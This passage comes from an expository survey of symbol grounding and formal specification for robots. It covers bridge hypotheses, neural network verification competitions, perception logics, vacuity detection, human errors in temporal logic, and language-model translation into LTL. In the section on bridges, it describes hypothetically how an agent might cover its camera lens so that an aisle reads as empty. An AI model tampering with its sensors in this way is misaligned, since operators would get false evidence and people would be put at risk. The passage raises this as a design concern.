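This reply to the grounding objection has much in its favour. The counter contains no symbol for a person, so nobody has to explain how such a symbol acquires its meaning. Whether the counter reads zero when the aisle is empty depends on the beams, the walls and the people, not on whether any engineer remembers what the counter is for. The designer's proof does contain the word Person, but the designer learned its meaning in the ordinary way.

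Harnad could object that the same state carries too much information. A reading of zero also indicates that there have been equal numbers of crossings in each direction since the reset, and that there are no human hearts in the aisle. Nothing in the circuit determines which of these the state means. This is a serious objection to a theory of meaning, but an operator who needs only the information about people can ignore the rest.

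The definition also allows no exceptions. If a hidden door makes n = 0 possible while Ana is inside, the counter never carried the information that the aisle was empty, even on days when it was. To treat the counter as generally sound but occasionally wrong, a designer has to add probabilities or state the conditions under which it works.

### Bridges between data and world

In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's approach, the designer knows how the sensors work and what surrounds them. A machine that has to learn this itself needs bridge hypotheses, which relate its sensory data to its description of the physical world, such as "The input is 1 when something interrupts the light between these two posts." Bensinger (2014) discusses them in *Bridge Collapse*, a post on the AI discussion site LessWrong. Shanahan's sensor axioms serve the same purpose, but the designer writes them and the robot never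 revises them.

The post is about agents that learn such connections and whose hardware is part of the world they describe. Bensinger contrasts these with what he calls Cartesian agents, which treat their own computations as separate from the physical world. His main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing power. It considers every computable environment that could produce its inputs, but none of these environments contains AIXI's own computation.

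A camera shows why this could matter. Let the warehouse robot's input be 1 when the camera shows a person and 0 when it doesn't, and suppose the robot looks for ways to make aisle 4 empty. If its bridge hypothesis identifies "empty" with an input of 0, covering the lens is a perfect plan. A better hypothesis includes the hardware:

(Occupied(aisle4,t) ∧ LensClear(t) ∧ Powered(t)) → Input(t) = 1

With this axiom, the lens must be clear and the power must be on for an input of 0 to show that the aisle is empty. Covering the lens removes the evidence but doesn't move Ana. In the comments, Bensinger worries that a Cartesian agent might regard tampering with its camera as a way to change reality as a whole. He also says he can't predict such agents' mistakes well enough to rely on patching them.

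The commenter V_V doubted that the distinction is fundamental. V_V argued that a sufficiently capable agent will learn a model of itself if that model helps to predict its observations, just as people who start with an intuitive belief in a separate mind come to accept that drugs and injuries affect thinking. Bensinger granted that an agent could foresee its own destruction indirectly, but he wanted it to reason about all the physical conditions its computation depends on. V_V's argument is persuasive for an agent that can make mistakes and survive them. It is less reassuring for an operator, because a robot may have to hit somebody before it learns that a dirty lens had hidden them.

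Designers must also decide how wide a range of worlds the hypotheses should allow. Bensinger notes that designers in about 1900 might have restricted an AI to hypotheses about arrangements of atoms, and asks which of today's assumptions an AI should be able to revise. The designer of a warehouse robot can hold most of these assumptions fixed. But if people stand upright in every hypothesis on the list, the list rules out the possibility that Ben is kneeling even before the camera takes a picture.

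### A claimed proof that grounding has no algorithm

Liu (2025), in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, claims to prove that no formal system can ground its own symbols and that no fixed algorithm can ground them either. If this were right, every method so far would face a limit that better engineering couldn't remove.

He defines a symbolic language as a set S of symbols, a function D that gives the symbols used to define each symbol, and a set G of symbols that count as directly grounded and have no definitions. The closure C(s) of a symbol s contains s, the symbols in its definition, the symbols in their definitions, and so on. A symbol s is groundable if C(s) contains at least one member of G.

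This condition is weak. If a designer defines Person in terms of Hat and Foreman, and a camera grounds only Hat, Person counts as groundable even though nothing connects Foreman to the world.

Liu first considers a system in which G is empty. No set shares a member with the empty set, so by definition no symbol is groundable. He then assumes that the system includes arithmetic, which lets him construct a sentence U that is true exactly when U is ungroundable. Such sentences are the standard tool for proving limits of formal systems, but this one is harmless because the system can define "groundable" as a property that nothing has and then prove U. Liu objects that a system shouldn't prove sentences that are meaningless by its own definitions, but when G is empty, the same objection applies to 0 = 0.

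His second theorem concerns systems in which G is finite and not empty. The sentence P is now equivalent to "P is not groundable by G". If P were groundable, the system would prove that P is false, and Liu takes this to contradict the system's consistency. There would be a contradiction only if every groundable sentence had to be true, and no definition requires that. For example, "Ana is in aisle 4" and "Ana is not in aisle 4" contain the same grounded symbols, but one of them is false.

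The theorem has a simple counterexample. Suppose G contains the symbol 0 and a sentence counts as defined by the symbols in it. In the usual construction, P contains a long numeral built from 0, so P is groundable. P is also false, and the system can prove this without inconsistency.

According to the third theorem, no general rule inside the system could ground every sentence that needs it. One part of the argument is that deduction can't introduce a symbol for an experience that the system has no symbol for yet. But Shanahan's robot creates a new symbol A when it hits something, using an algorithm written in advance rather than deduction. In the other part, the system has proved P, and then a rule links P to a symbol that is already grounded, which makes P groundable and therefore false. Liu calls this a contradiction, but the rule has changed the definitions. P was true under the old definitions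 and is false under the new ones, just as "Ana is in aisle 4" can be true before she walks out and false afterwards.

In his last theorem, Liu adds a fixed algorithm that decides when to ground new symbols. He treats the system and the algorithm as one larger system and applies his second theorem to it, so his proof contains the same mistake about groundable sentences. He also assumes that the fixed rules and initial axioms completely determine how the larger system develops. This is false of a robot with a camera, because even if its program never changes, what it does also depends on whether Ana is in front of the lens.

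## Using a neural network's output as a logical predicate

A designer who gives a robot a camera usually adds a neural network that somebody has trained, on labelled pictures, to report whether a person is in view. This replaces In(p,a,t), which is about people, with the verdict of a detector. For aisle 4, let detected4 be true whenever the detector reports a person there. The robot's program can obey

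G(enter4 → ¬detected4)

without exception, because it only has to read a value in its own memory before it moves. But the operator wanted

G(enter4 → ¬occupied4)

and this follows only with a further premise, G(occupied4 → detected4), which means that the detector never misses anybody. Nobody can promise that for a camera. A designer who leaves the premise unstated is making the closed-world assumption about a list that a fallible detector writes, and reads "no person detected" as "no person".

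### What a 2% miss rate amounts to

Suppose the robot checks aisles 1,000 times a day, a person is in the aisle at 1% of these checks, and the detector misses 2% of those people. The robot then checks an occupied aisle 10 times a day and wrongly enters one 0.2 times a day on average, or 73 times a year. That year's log contains no violations of the formula about detections.

The chance that someone is in an aisle after the detector reports "no person" also depends on the time of day. If the detector never gives a false alarm, that chance can be about 1 in 5,000, but it rises to about 1 in 51 around the change of shift, when half the checked aisles might be occupied. An operator who lets the robot enter when an aisle is "very probably empty" therefore needs to know how busy the aisle is as well as how accurate the detector is.

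Looking again helps only when the cause of a miss doesn't last. Suppose the robot looks three times and enters only if the detector reports nobody each time. If the misses are independent, all three looks fail with probability 0.02³, or 0.000008, and the robot makes one wrongful entry in about 34 years. But if Ben is kneeling behind a pallet, it hides him from all three looks. If every miss is like this, the rate stays at 73 a year. If only a quarter of the misses have a lasting cause, they still produce about 18 wrongful entries a year, however many times the robot looks. Adding a heat sensor or a camera at the far end might reduce that number, because it fails for different reasons.

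Extra looks also reduce the number of deliveries. If the detector wrongly reports a person in 3% of looks at empty aisles, and these errors are independent, the robot turns away from about 30 empty aisles a day with one look per aisle and about 86 with three.

The operator could instead write an error rate into the specification, for example one wrongful entry in ten years. The robot checks 36,500 occupied aisles in that time, so the detector may miss at most one person in 36,500. A detector with miss rate m passes n independent tests with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 3/m. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector meets the required rate therefore takes about 110,000 tests on occupied aisles with no misses. The share of tests in which people kneel behind pallets also has to match the share at work.

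### Requirements for a collision-avoidance network

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove properties of the network itself. One of their standard examples is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft, the direction θ to it, its heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds v and w of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

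Since every input is a physical quantity, a designer can write requirements on the inputs directly. Guy Katz and colleagues published ten of them in 2017, along with a verifier called Reluplex. One is

(1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 ∧ −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 ∧ ψ ≥ 3.10 ∧ v ≥ 980 ∧ w ≥ 960) → ∃k Score(k) < Score(clear)

In words, if another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying fast towards one's own, the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict". A pilot can read this and point out what it misses. For example, the heading ψ runs from −π to π, so an aircraft approaching a degree off head-on may have a heading of about 3.12 or −3.12, depending on the side, and the formula covers only the first. The formula also concerns only a single advisory. Whether two aircraft stay apart when the pilot follows a series of advisories depends on how they fly, which the network doesn't describe.

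To check infinitely many inputs, the leading tools compute bounds on what each part of the network can output. Take a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the designer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose because h₁ and h₂ can't both be large, so the tool splits the problem into two cases. If x ≥ 0, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1, which completes the proof. An ACAS Xu network contains 300 such max operations, and in the worst case each one doubles the number of cases.

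In 2017 some of these proofs took days and others never finished. They are now routine, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition's organizers checked four of the requirements on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. Three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds each, finding 139 proofs that a network meets a requirement and 47 counterexamples, which are inputs where a network breaks one.

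### Small changes to a picture

A picture of 52 by 52 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 8,112 numbers. Nobody has a formula in those numbers that is true of exactly the pictures that show a pedestrian, and anyone who had one wouldn't need to train a detector. Researchers therefore mostly take a particular picture x and try to prove

∀x′ (‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε → Label(x′) = Label(x))

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any number in the input. The formula requires the network's label to stay the same when each number changes by at most ε, a property called local robustness. In one set of image problems that was new in 2026, ε is 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most one, two or eight of its 256 levels.

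The formula only compares one label with another and contains no predicate for a person. If x shows Ben kneeling and the network labels it "no person", a proof of local robustness shows that the network will also miss him in every slightly altered copy. Researchers can avoid this by starting from pictures that the network labels correctly, but the proof still covers only close neighbours of those pictures. Tomorrow's picture of aisle 4 will almost certainly not be among them. Shifting the camera's view by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by far more than 8/255, and so can a cloud passing over a skylight.

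Even this limited robustness reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report figures for networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. A network trained for changes of 2/255 labels 83.54% of the test pictures correctly, and a verifier can prove that the label stays correct under all permitted changes for 66.04%. For changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%. Sorting pictures into ten classes is a different task from detecting people, but an operator worried about a 2% miss rate can't ignore a loss of accuracy that large.

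Some of the competition's benchmarks use changes closer to what happens to a real camera. MetaRoom covers camera movements, but only tiny ones, such as 0.01 mm forwards or 0.00025 degrees to the side. Another benchmark uses a much reduced version of the object detector YOLO and requires it to still find the object with at least one of its boxes after a small change to the picture.

A more ambitious benchmark adds a second network that generates a picture of the road with a vehicle at a requested distance. The verifier treats both networks as one and checks that the estimated distance stays close to the requested one. The input again has a physical meaning, as in ACAS Xu. However, the proof covers only generated pictures. Applying it to real ones requires a new environment assumption, that real cameras produce pictures like the generated ones, which verifying the two networks does not confirm.

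### How far the verifiers have got

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks. In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the competition had 24 regular and 6 additional benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or about 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

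The 94% depends a good deal on which problems people submitted. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems from the provably robust image networks. These problems are harder than average because the person who chose them deliberately included some that the tool had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

A verifier may also have bugs that make its answers wrong. In a competition for verifiers, the organizers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They counted 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for one new tool, 94 for the tool in fourth place, and one for the winner. The new tool's developer blames a last-minute bug. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. If every tool overlooks the same counterexample, nobody notices. One benchmark therefore contains counterexamples that its designers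 deliberately hid. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but computers round at every step. When two scores are almost equal, this rounding can make a network behave differently from its idealized version.

### The embedding gap

Engineers usually rescale physical quantities before feeding them to a network, so a requirement stated in feet and radians must be translated into the rescaled values. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect properties stated about the problem with properties of the network's inputs and outputs. Their language, also called Vehicle, lets users state a property once, in units that people understand, and translates it automatically.

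Their example is a simulated car on a straight road six metres wide, with a cross-wind. At each step a network receives the current reading x of the car's distance from the centre line and the previous reading y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways speed. The environment assumption is that the wind shifts by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. The car must never leave the road. The proof has three parts:

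1. **The road.** The designer proves that the car stays on the road if |c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. With no steering and a steady wind, the car would repeat its last sideways movement, so from positions q and then p it would go to 2p − q. Steering adds c, and a shift in the wind adds at most 1. Using the readings instead of the true positions adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, the next reading is within 3.25, and the argument can start again.
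2. **The translation.** The car's software adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled readings, the condition on c becomes 2.75 < c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25.
3. **The network.** A verifier called Marabou shows that the trained network satisfies the translated condition.

Vehicle does the translation, passes the result to Marabou, and exports the verified property to Agda, a proof assistant in which the designer has proved the part about the road. A designer who translated by hand and added 3 instead of 4 might get a valid proof about the wrong stretch of road. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network's file, so retraining the network invalidates the proof.

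Agda still has to accept Vehicle's result about the network without checking it, and Vehicle, like many verifiers, assumes exact arithmetic. Daggitt and colleagues call the car example a toy scenario and add that their method isn't easy to apply to computer vision, which lacks clearly defined criteria for correctness.

That last obstacle is much larger in the warehouse than on the road. For the car, one line of arithmetic translates the problem into the network's inputs. For aisle 4, the translation would have to map every arrangement of people, pallets and light to the picture that the camera takes. The proof about the road also relies on the sensor being off by at most 0.25 metres. No such bound applies when a detector misses Ben, because it gives no position for him at all.

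### Checking detections against one another

Designers can still state requirements on a detector's output, because some sequences of detections can't all be right. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, point to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian. Different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the system didn't settle on one class of object and so couldn't predict where the pedestrian would go.

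Timed Quality Temporal Logic, an earlier language for such requirements, extends temporal logic with variables for detected objects and with their classes and confidence scores. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic adds operators for regions of space, with which a designer can require, for instance, that the boxes around a car in successive frames overlap. One of its requirements is that a newly detected object receives a class within a second and then keeps it until it disappears. In the notation used here, the part about keeping the class is

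G ∀i@x (Class(i) > 0 → G ∀j ((n − x ≥ 1 ∧ j = i) → Class(j) = Class(i)))

The variables i and j range over the identity numbers of detected objects. The notation @x stores the number of the frame in which i was picked out, so Class(i) keeps referring to the class i had in that frame. The variable n is the number of the frame under inspection, and class 0 means "not yet classified". The formula means that once an object has a class, it has the same class in every later frame in which it appears.

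Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested this formula on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, with detections from a network called SqueezeDet. The frames violate the formula because SqueezeDet labels one object a cyclist in the second frame, with a confidence of 0.57, and a pedestrian in the third, 0.04 seconds later, with a confidence of 0.65. They also violate a requirement that every new object appear in the next two frames.

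That second requirement would be useful in the warehouse. A person just detected in the middle of aisle 4 can't have left it 0.04 seconds later, so a monitor could hold the robot back even though the latest frame contains no detection. This check doesn't require knowing who is really in the aisle. It catches intermittent misses, which repeated looks also catch. It doesn't catch lasting misses, because "for all i" ranges over detected objects, so a person the detector never finds can't make the formula false. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector always detects objects.

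They also assume that each object keeps the same identity number, and they assigned the numbers by hand for the six frames. A tracking program that gave an object a new number whenever its class changed would still satisfy the formula about classes. They describe an alternative that compares objects whose boxes overlap instead of relying on the numbers, but its formulas are longer and take more computation to check.

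Their tool also found mismatches in KITTI's own labels when they treated the labels as a detector's output. This affects the wrongful-entry calculation because people normally measure a miss rate by comparing detections with labels. If the labels omit the same kneeling workers that the detector misses, the test doesn't count those misses, and the true rate is above 2%.

Their tool works on recordings. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, had built a monitor that checks such formulas while the system runs, and connected it to a driving simulator. A monitor like this must keep up with the system, which limits the formulas a designer can use. No fast method is known for checking arbitrary formulas of Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, though a restricted class can be checked in polynomial time.

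### Predicates with degrees of truth

A program turns a detector's score into a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold. In *CALM*, Jacobson, Maley and Xue (2025) keep the score and build a logic on it. Their predicates take values from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from 1.

Suppose a program has to place a potted plant to the left of the sink in a picture of a kitchen. The predicate Leftof returns 0 unless the plant's centre is to the left of the sink's left edge. If the plant passes this test, a neural network supplies a value that depends on the picture. In the paper's example, a spot on the counter gets 0.8, a spot on the floor gets 0.2, and a spot to the right of the sink gets 0. The network learned such preferences by training to put back objects that the researchers had removed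 from pictures.

In the main test, programs received the picture and only half of the spatial relations, and had to return missing objects to their places. CALM got 92.2% right, a classical logic program 86.3%, and a large vision-language model 59.4%. In a separate study, people judged that CALM's maps of suitable places matched the instructions better than maps from a neural network without logic. The lead over classical logic is moderate, and the test doesn't demand much precision, because many places in a kitchen are acceptable for an object and a bad choice does no harm.

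CALM guarantees that a placement which breaks a hard condition gets the value 0. The guarantee applies to boxes drawn on a picture, and Jacobson and colleagues suggest using a detector such as YOLO to draw the boxes for existing objects. If the detector draws the sink's box in the wrong place, the program enforces the condition relative to that place instead of the sink's real position.

A designer shouldn't read CALM's graded values as probabilities that a statement is true. To find the value for a position, CALM repeatedly divides the range of positions into parts, gives the parts shares that add up to 1, and multiplies the shares of the parts that contain the position. If 256 positions are equally good, each gets 1/256. A finer grid therefore lowers the values, and a threshold of 0.5 that works on a coarse grid may reject every position on a fine one.

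CALM's rule for "there exists" could miss a person in an aisle. The rule takes the highest value among the candidates and compares it with a threshold. Suppose the camera shows 20 dim shapes and Person has the value 0.1 for each. The highest value is 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the aisle counts as empty. If the values were independent probabilities, the chance that at least one shape is a person would be about 88%.

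Other methods do give probabilistic guarantees. Two of the tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, can use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that bases its guarantee on a sample of cases. A simple version for the warehouse would start with 999 pictures of occupied aisles. The designer notes the detector's highest score for a person in each picture and sets the threshold at the lowest of these 999 scores. If the next picture of an occupied aisle comes from the same source as the sample, the chance that its score falls below the threshold is at most 1 in 1,000, however the network works internally. With 10 such checks a day, this means fewer than four wrongful entries a year on average, instead of 73.

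How often the robot waits unnecessarily depends on the picture in the sample where the person is hardest to detect. If that picture shows only the top of someone's cap above a pallet, the threshold may be so low that the robot also waits for shadows. The guarantee no longer applies during a stocktake, when far more people kneel than in the sample.

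## Checking that the formula says what was meant

Suppose the detector is perfect and somebody has proved that the robot obeys G(enter4 → ¬occupied4). The proof shows that the robot's program satisfies the formula, but no proof can show that the formula matches what the operator wanted, because proofs relate formal statements and an intention isn't one. If the operator writes the intention down as a second formula, a program can check whether the two agree, but somebody still has to judge whether the second formula expresses what the operator meant. *Testing Specifications In Dafny* (2024), on a programming language with a built-in verifier, accepts that nobody can prove a specification correct and proposes ways to test it instead.

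Testing means looking for signs that something is wrong, such as the floating stack of pallets or a specification that no controller can meet. Another sign is a formula that the system satisfies too easily.

### Satisfied for the wrong reason

The formula G(request → F grant), or "every request is eventually granted", is true of a system that never receives a request, just as a robot that never leaves its charger obeys the aisle rule. Logicians say that such a formula holds vacuously. If an engineer has connected the request line to the wrong pin, so that no requests arrive, the verifier still reports success.

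Vacuity detection replaces part of the formula with something that makes the whole harder to satisfy, then runs the check again. If the system still passes, the replaced part made no difference. The aisle rule allows two such replacements:

| Replacement | Stronger formula | Meaning if the robot still passes |
|---|---|---|
| ¬occupied4 becomes "false" | G ¬enter4 | The robot never enters aisle 4 |
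| enter4 becomes "true" | G ¬occupied4 | Nobody is ever in aisle 4 |

The second case is easy to overlook. If a designer checks the robot against a mathematical description of the warehouse and forgets to let people walk into aisle 4 in that description, the proof is valid but useless, because it doesn't cover what the robot does when someone is there.

In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Haifa published an efficient method for finding vacuous formulas. They reported that about 20% of formulas typically held vacuously during the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that each case pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the description of the environment. The figure comes from the engineers' experience rather than a controlled count, but it is high for formulas that specialists wrote.

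Ben-David and Kupferman report in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that other users have found some of the warnings meaningless. If a system that passes the rule about requests also passes G ¬request, nobody ever requests anything, which is alarming. If it also passes GF grant, it keeps issuing grants whether or not anybody asks, which may simply be how it works. Ben-David and Kupferman rank such results by how likely the stronger formula is to hold of a random sequence. If a coin toss decides at each step whether there is a request, one will come sooner or later, so G ¬request has probability 0. By the same reasoning, GF grant has probability 1, so a system that passes it needs no special explanation. Both of the stronger formulas for the aisle rule have probability 0.

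Requirements can also make each other vacuous before anybody has built a system. Suppose the operator adds that the robot must sound its horn whenever it enters an occupied aisle:

G((enter4 ∧ occupied4) → horn)

A robot that obeys the aisle rule can't break the horn rule, because the horn rule's condition is never met. The operator should find out whether the horn rule is unnecessary or whether its writer expected the robot to enter occupied aisles sometimes.

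### Writing and reading temporal logic

A formula can pass all these checks and still express the wrong requirement, so somebody has to read it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examines how well people do this. The work began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

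In the first of four rounds, 90 students on a logic course wrote and answered questions, which the researchers used to prepare the later rounds. The participants then translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, mostly about coloured lights or a toy-like locomotive. They also judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. The share of wrong translations was:

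| | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

All the researchers had used or encountered temporal logic before, and 22 of them worked at least partly on formal methods. Designers have to write formulas, and every group made about twice as many errors writing them as reading them.

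The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out G, the "always" operator. The formula enter4 → ¬occupied4 looks like the aisle rule, but without G it applies only to the first moment. A robot that starts the day on its charger therefore satisfies it, even if it later enters aisle 4 while the aisle is occupied.

Another error is harder to see. One question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. A typical wrong answer was

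F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

In words, at some moment the light is on, and from the next moment it is off for ever. That sounds right. Now take a light that is off, on, off, on, and then off for ever:

1. "Eventually" needs only one moment at which the part in brackets is true.
2. In the second state the light is on, but it will come on again, so the part in brackets is false.
3. In the fourth state the light is on and never comes on again. The part in brackets is true, and so is the whole formula.

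The light was on twice. The formula requires only that there be a last time, while people read "eventually" as if it picked out the first time the light is on. A correct version is

¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

which also keeps the light off until the moment in question. Twelve students in the second round, three in the fourth and two researchers in formal methods made this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. If the rule were that the robot enters the cold store exactly once, the wrong formula would let it go in and out all day, provided that it stopped eventually.

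About half of the 57 students also mistranslated "until", as though the second event need never happen. Greenman and colleagues list G(red) U ¬red as a common wrong answer but mistakenly call it unsatisfiable, which itself suggests how easy these formulas are to misread. The formula is true whenever the light is off in the first state, because the second event has then already happened and nothing has to hold before it. It is therefore equivalent to ¬red.

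The participants worked without a solver, and all the students took the same course with the same instructor, so the percentages may not apply to working engineers. Even a solver would miss a mistake that the designer made in both the formula and the system, because there would be no counterexample to find.

### Approving a specification by reading it

An operator who doesn't write formulas may still have to approve them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this using signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time windows to temporal logic. For example, G[0,10](distance > 2) means that the distance stays above 2 for the next ten seconds.

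The 62 participants were adults, 13 of whom counted as familiar with formal methods. After some training, each saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a starting position and a specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, whether the specification allowed losing plans, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

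Participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly on average, or 45%. Half the cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they did well on valid specifications but were usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which is the worst kind of error in a safety check. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they find one winning plan, even though the question is about all plans.

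Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. Some cases showed the specification in indented English and others as a decision tree, and neither format made a significant difference, although people preferred the English. The length of the specification made no significant difference either. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but people who had it were very confident in their answers, and no less confident when they were wrong.

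The task was new to all the participants and they had only a few dollars at stake, so people who check specifications for a living might do better. But the researchers also looked at 25 papers claiming that formal specifications are interpretable to humans, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

### Asking about examples

Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs next to the specification, and asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving a single one. Given two candidate formulas, a program can search for a sequence that satisfies one but not the other. For the two formulas about the red light, it might return the sequence with two flashes. The user then only has to say whether that sequence is acceptable.

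*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops a method for finding the formula a user intends in temporal logic over finite sequences. The user labels sequences as right or wrong and, when able, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it, so the program can start with millions of candidates. If each answer removed half of them, twenty answers would reduce a million candidates to one.

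For the warehouse, one of the program's questions might be whether the robot may enter aisle 4 at the moment Ana leaves it. This is much easier to answer than whether a formula is correct. But the method can only choose among formulas built from the propositions it has. If occupied4 is the only proposition about people, no sequence can distinguish Ana standing in the aisle from Ana reaching into it, so none of the program's questions will cover that difference.

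### Translation by language model

Designers increasingly have a language model write the formula. The simplest method is to prompt it with the instruction, a list of propositions and a few worked examples. Another is to train a smaller model on pairs of sentences and formulas. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) makes the model's task easier by having it write a restricted English, such as "always, if enter4, then not occupied4", which an ordinary program then converts into symbols.

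Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, don't generate text at all. Their translator uses a small classifier to answer multiple-choice questions about the instruction. Given "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", it determines that there is a place to visit, which one it is, that there is a place to avoid, and which one that is. A fixed program then assembles

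F street5 ∧ G ¬lot2

The symbol lot2 is true whenever the robot is in the parking lot, so a robot that starts there violates the formula immediately, even though it hasn't entered the lot. The aisle rule had the same mix-up between "enters" and "is in".

Researchers usually score a translation by comparing it with a reference formula that comes with the test. The two needn't look alike. A program checks whether any sequence satisfies one and not the other, and if there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the translation counts as correct. Schön and colleagues report these percentages of correct translations:

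| | Robot errands with new place names | Formula shapes absent from training | Commands to a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their classifier | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Best small language model they trained | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low setting | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |

The two large models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had only one run each. The classifier can run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. That is the purpose of the work, because a rover in a mine may have no connection to a data centre.

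The program that assembles the classifier's formulas can only produce well-formed ones, which obey the grammar of temporal logic, so a verifier can read them all. Yet a third of the formulas for the unfamiliar shapes are wrong. Obeying the grammar doesn't make a formula faithful, which means true of the same sequences as the user's intention.

Nearly all the mistakes on the errands came from choosing the wrong answer to a question, rather than from gaps in the researchers' list of questions. The list could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas, so gaps account for failures on at most 0.6% of the errands.

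### What goes wrong in a translation

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, classified the errors in their language models' failed translations. Only two formulas had syntax errors. In 32 cases part of the requirement was missing, in 29 a proposition was badly formulated, and in 23 the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement. Some formulas had several of these faults.

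An omitted condition is hard to spot because the formula still looks complete. Suppose the robot may enter aisle 4 only if the aisle is clear and the gate is open. The formula G(enter4 → ¬occupied4) is well formed, but it leaves out the gate, so it allows the robot to enter while the gate is closed.

Automatic filters remove some bad output. Quansah and Bonnah's system tries to repair formulas that no sequence satisfies or that every sequence satisfies, and rejects those it can't repair. On their test data, 86% of the formulas passed but only 28% were equivalent to the reference, so at least 58 of every 100 outputs were wrong and still passed the filter. G(enter4 → occupied4), which allows the robot to enter only when somebody is there, would also pass. The gap between the two percentages is a more lasting finding than the 28% itself, which comes from an older and smaller model than those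 in the table, tested on requirements from thirteen fields, and is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do.

Quansah and Bonnah's system also explains formulas in English, so that people who know the application can check them without reading temporal logic. An explanation could reveal the missing gate, but it is less likely to reveal the error about the red light, because the English for the wrong formula sounds like what the user asked for.

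A translation can have the right structure but the wrong symbols, so measuring structure alone can overstate a translator's accuracy. *GinSign* (2025) measures both in several settings, including a warehouse. Lang2LTL, an earlier translator, got the structure right in 100% of the warehouse instructions when placeholders stood in for the propositions. It got only 38.8% right when it also had to replace each placeholder with the correct symbol from the robot's software. The GinSign system, which focuses on this replacement step, got 95.0% right.

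Equivalence checks need both formulas to use the same symbols, but a correct translation may use clear4 where the reference uses empty4. Partly for this reason, *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which concerns a logic of what groups of agents can bring about, uses language models to judge whether a translation preserves the meaning. It compares six such judges with an expert audit.

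All these scores depend on reference formulas that somebody had to write. When Greenman and colleagues asked researchers to write formulas, 28% of the answers were wrong. The rover's test commands were also paraphrases produced by a language model, so each had a definite formula behind it from the start. Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are scarce. An operator who types "keep out of people's way" has no formula in mind for the translator to recover.

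### From written policies to rules

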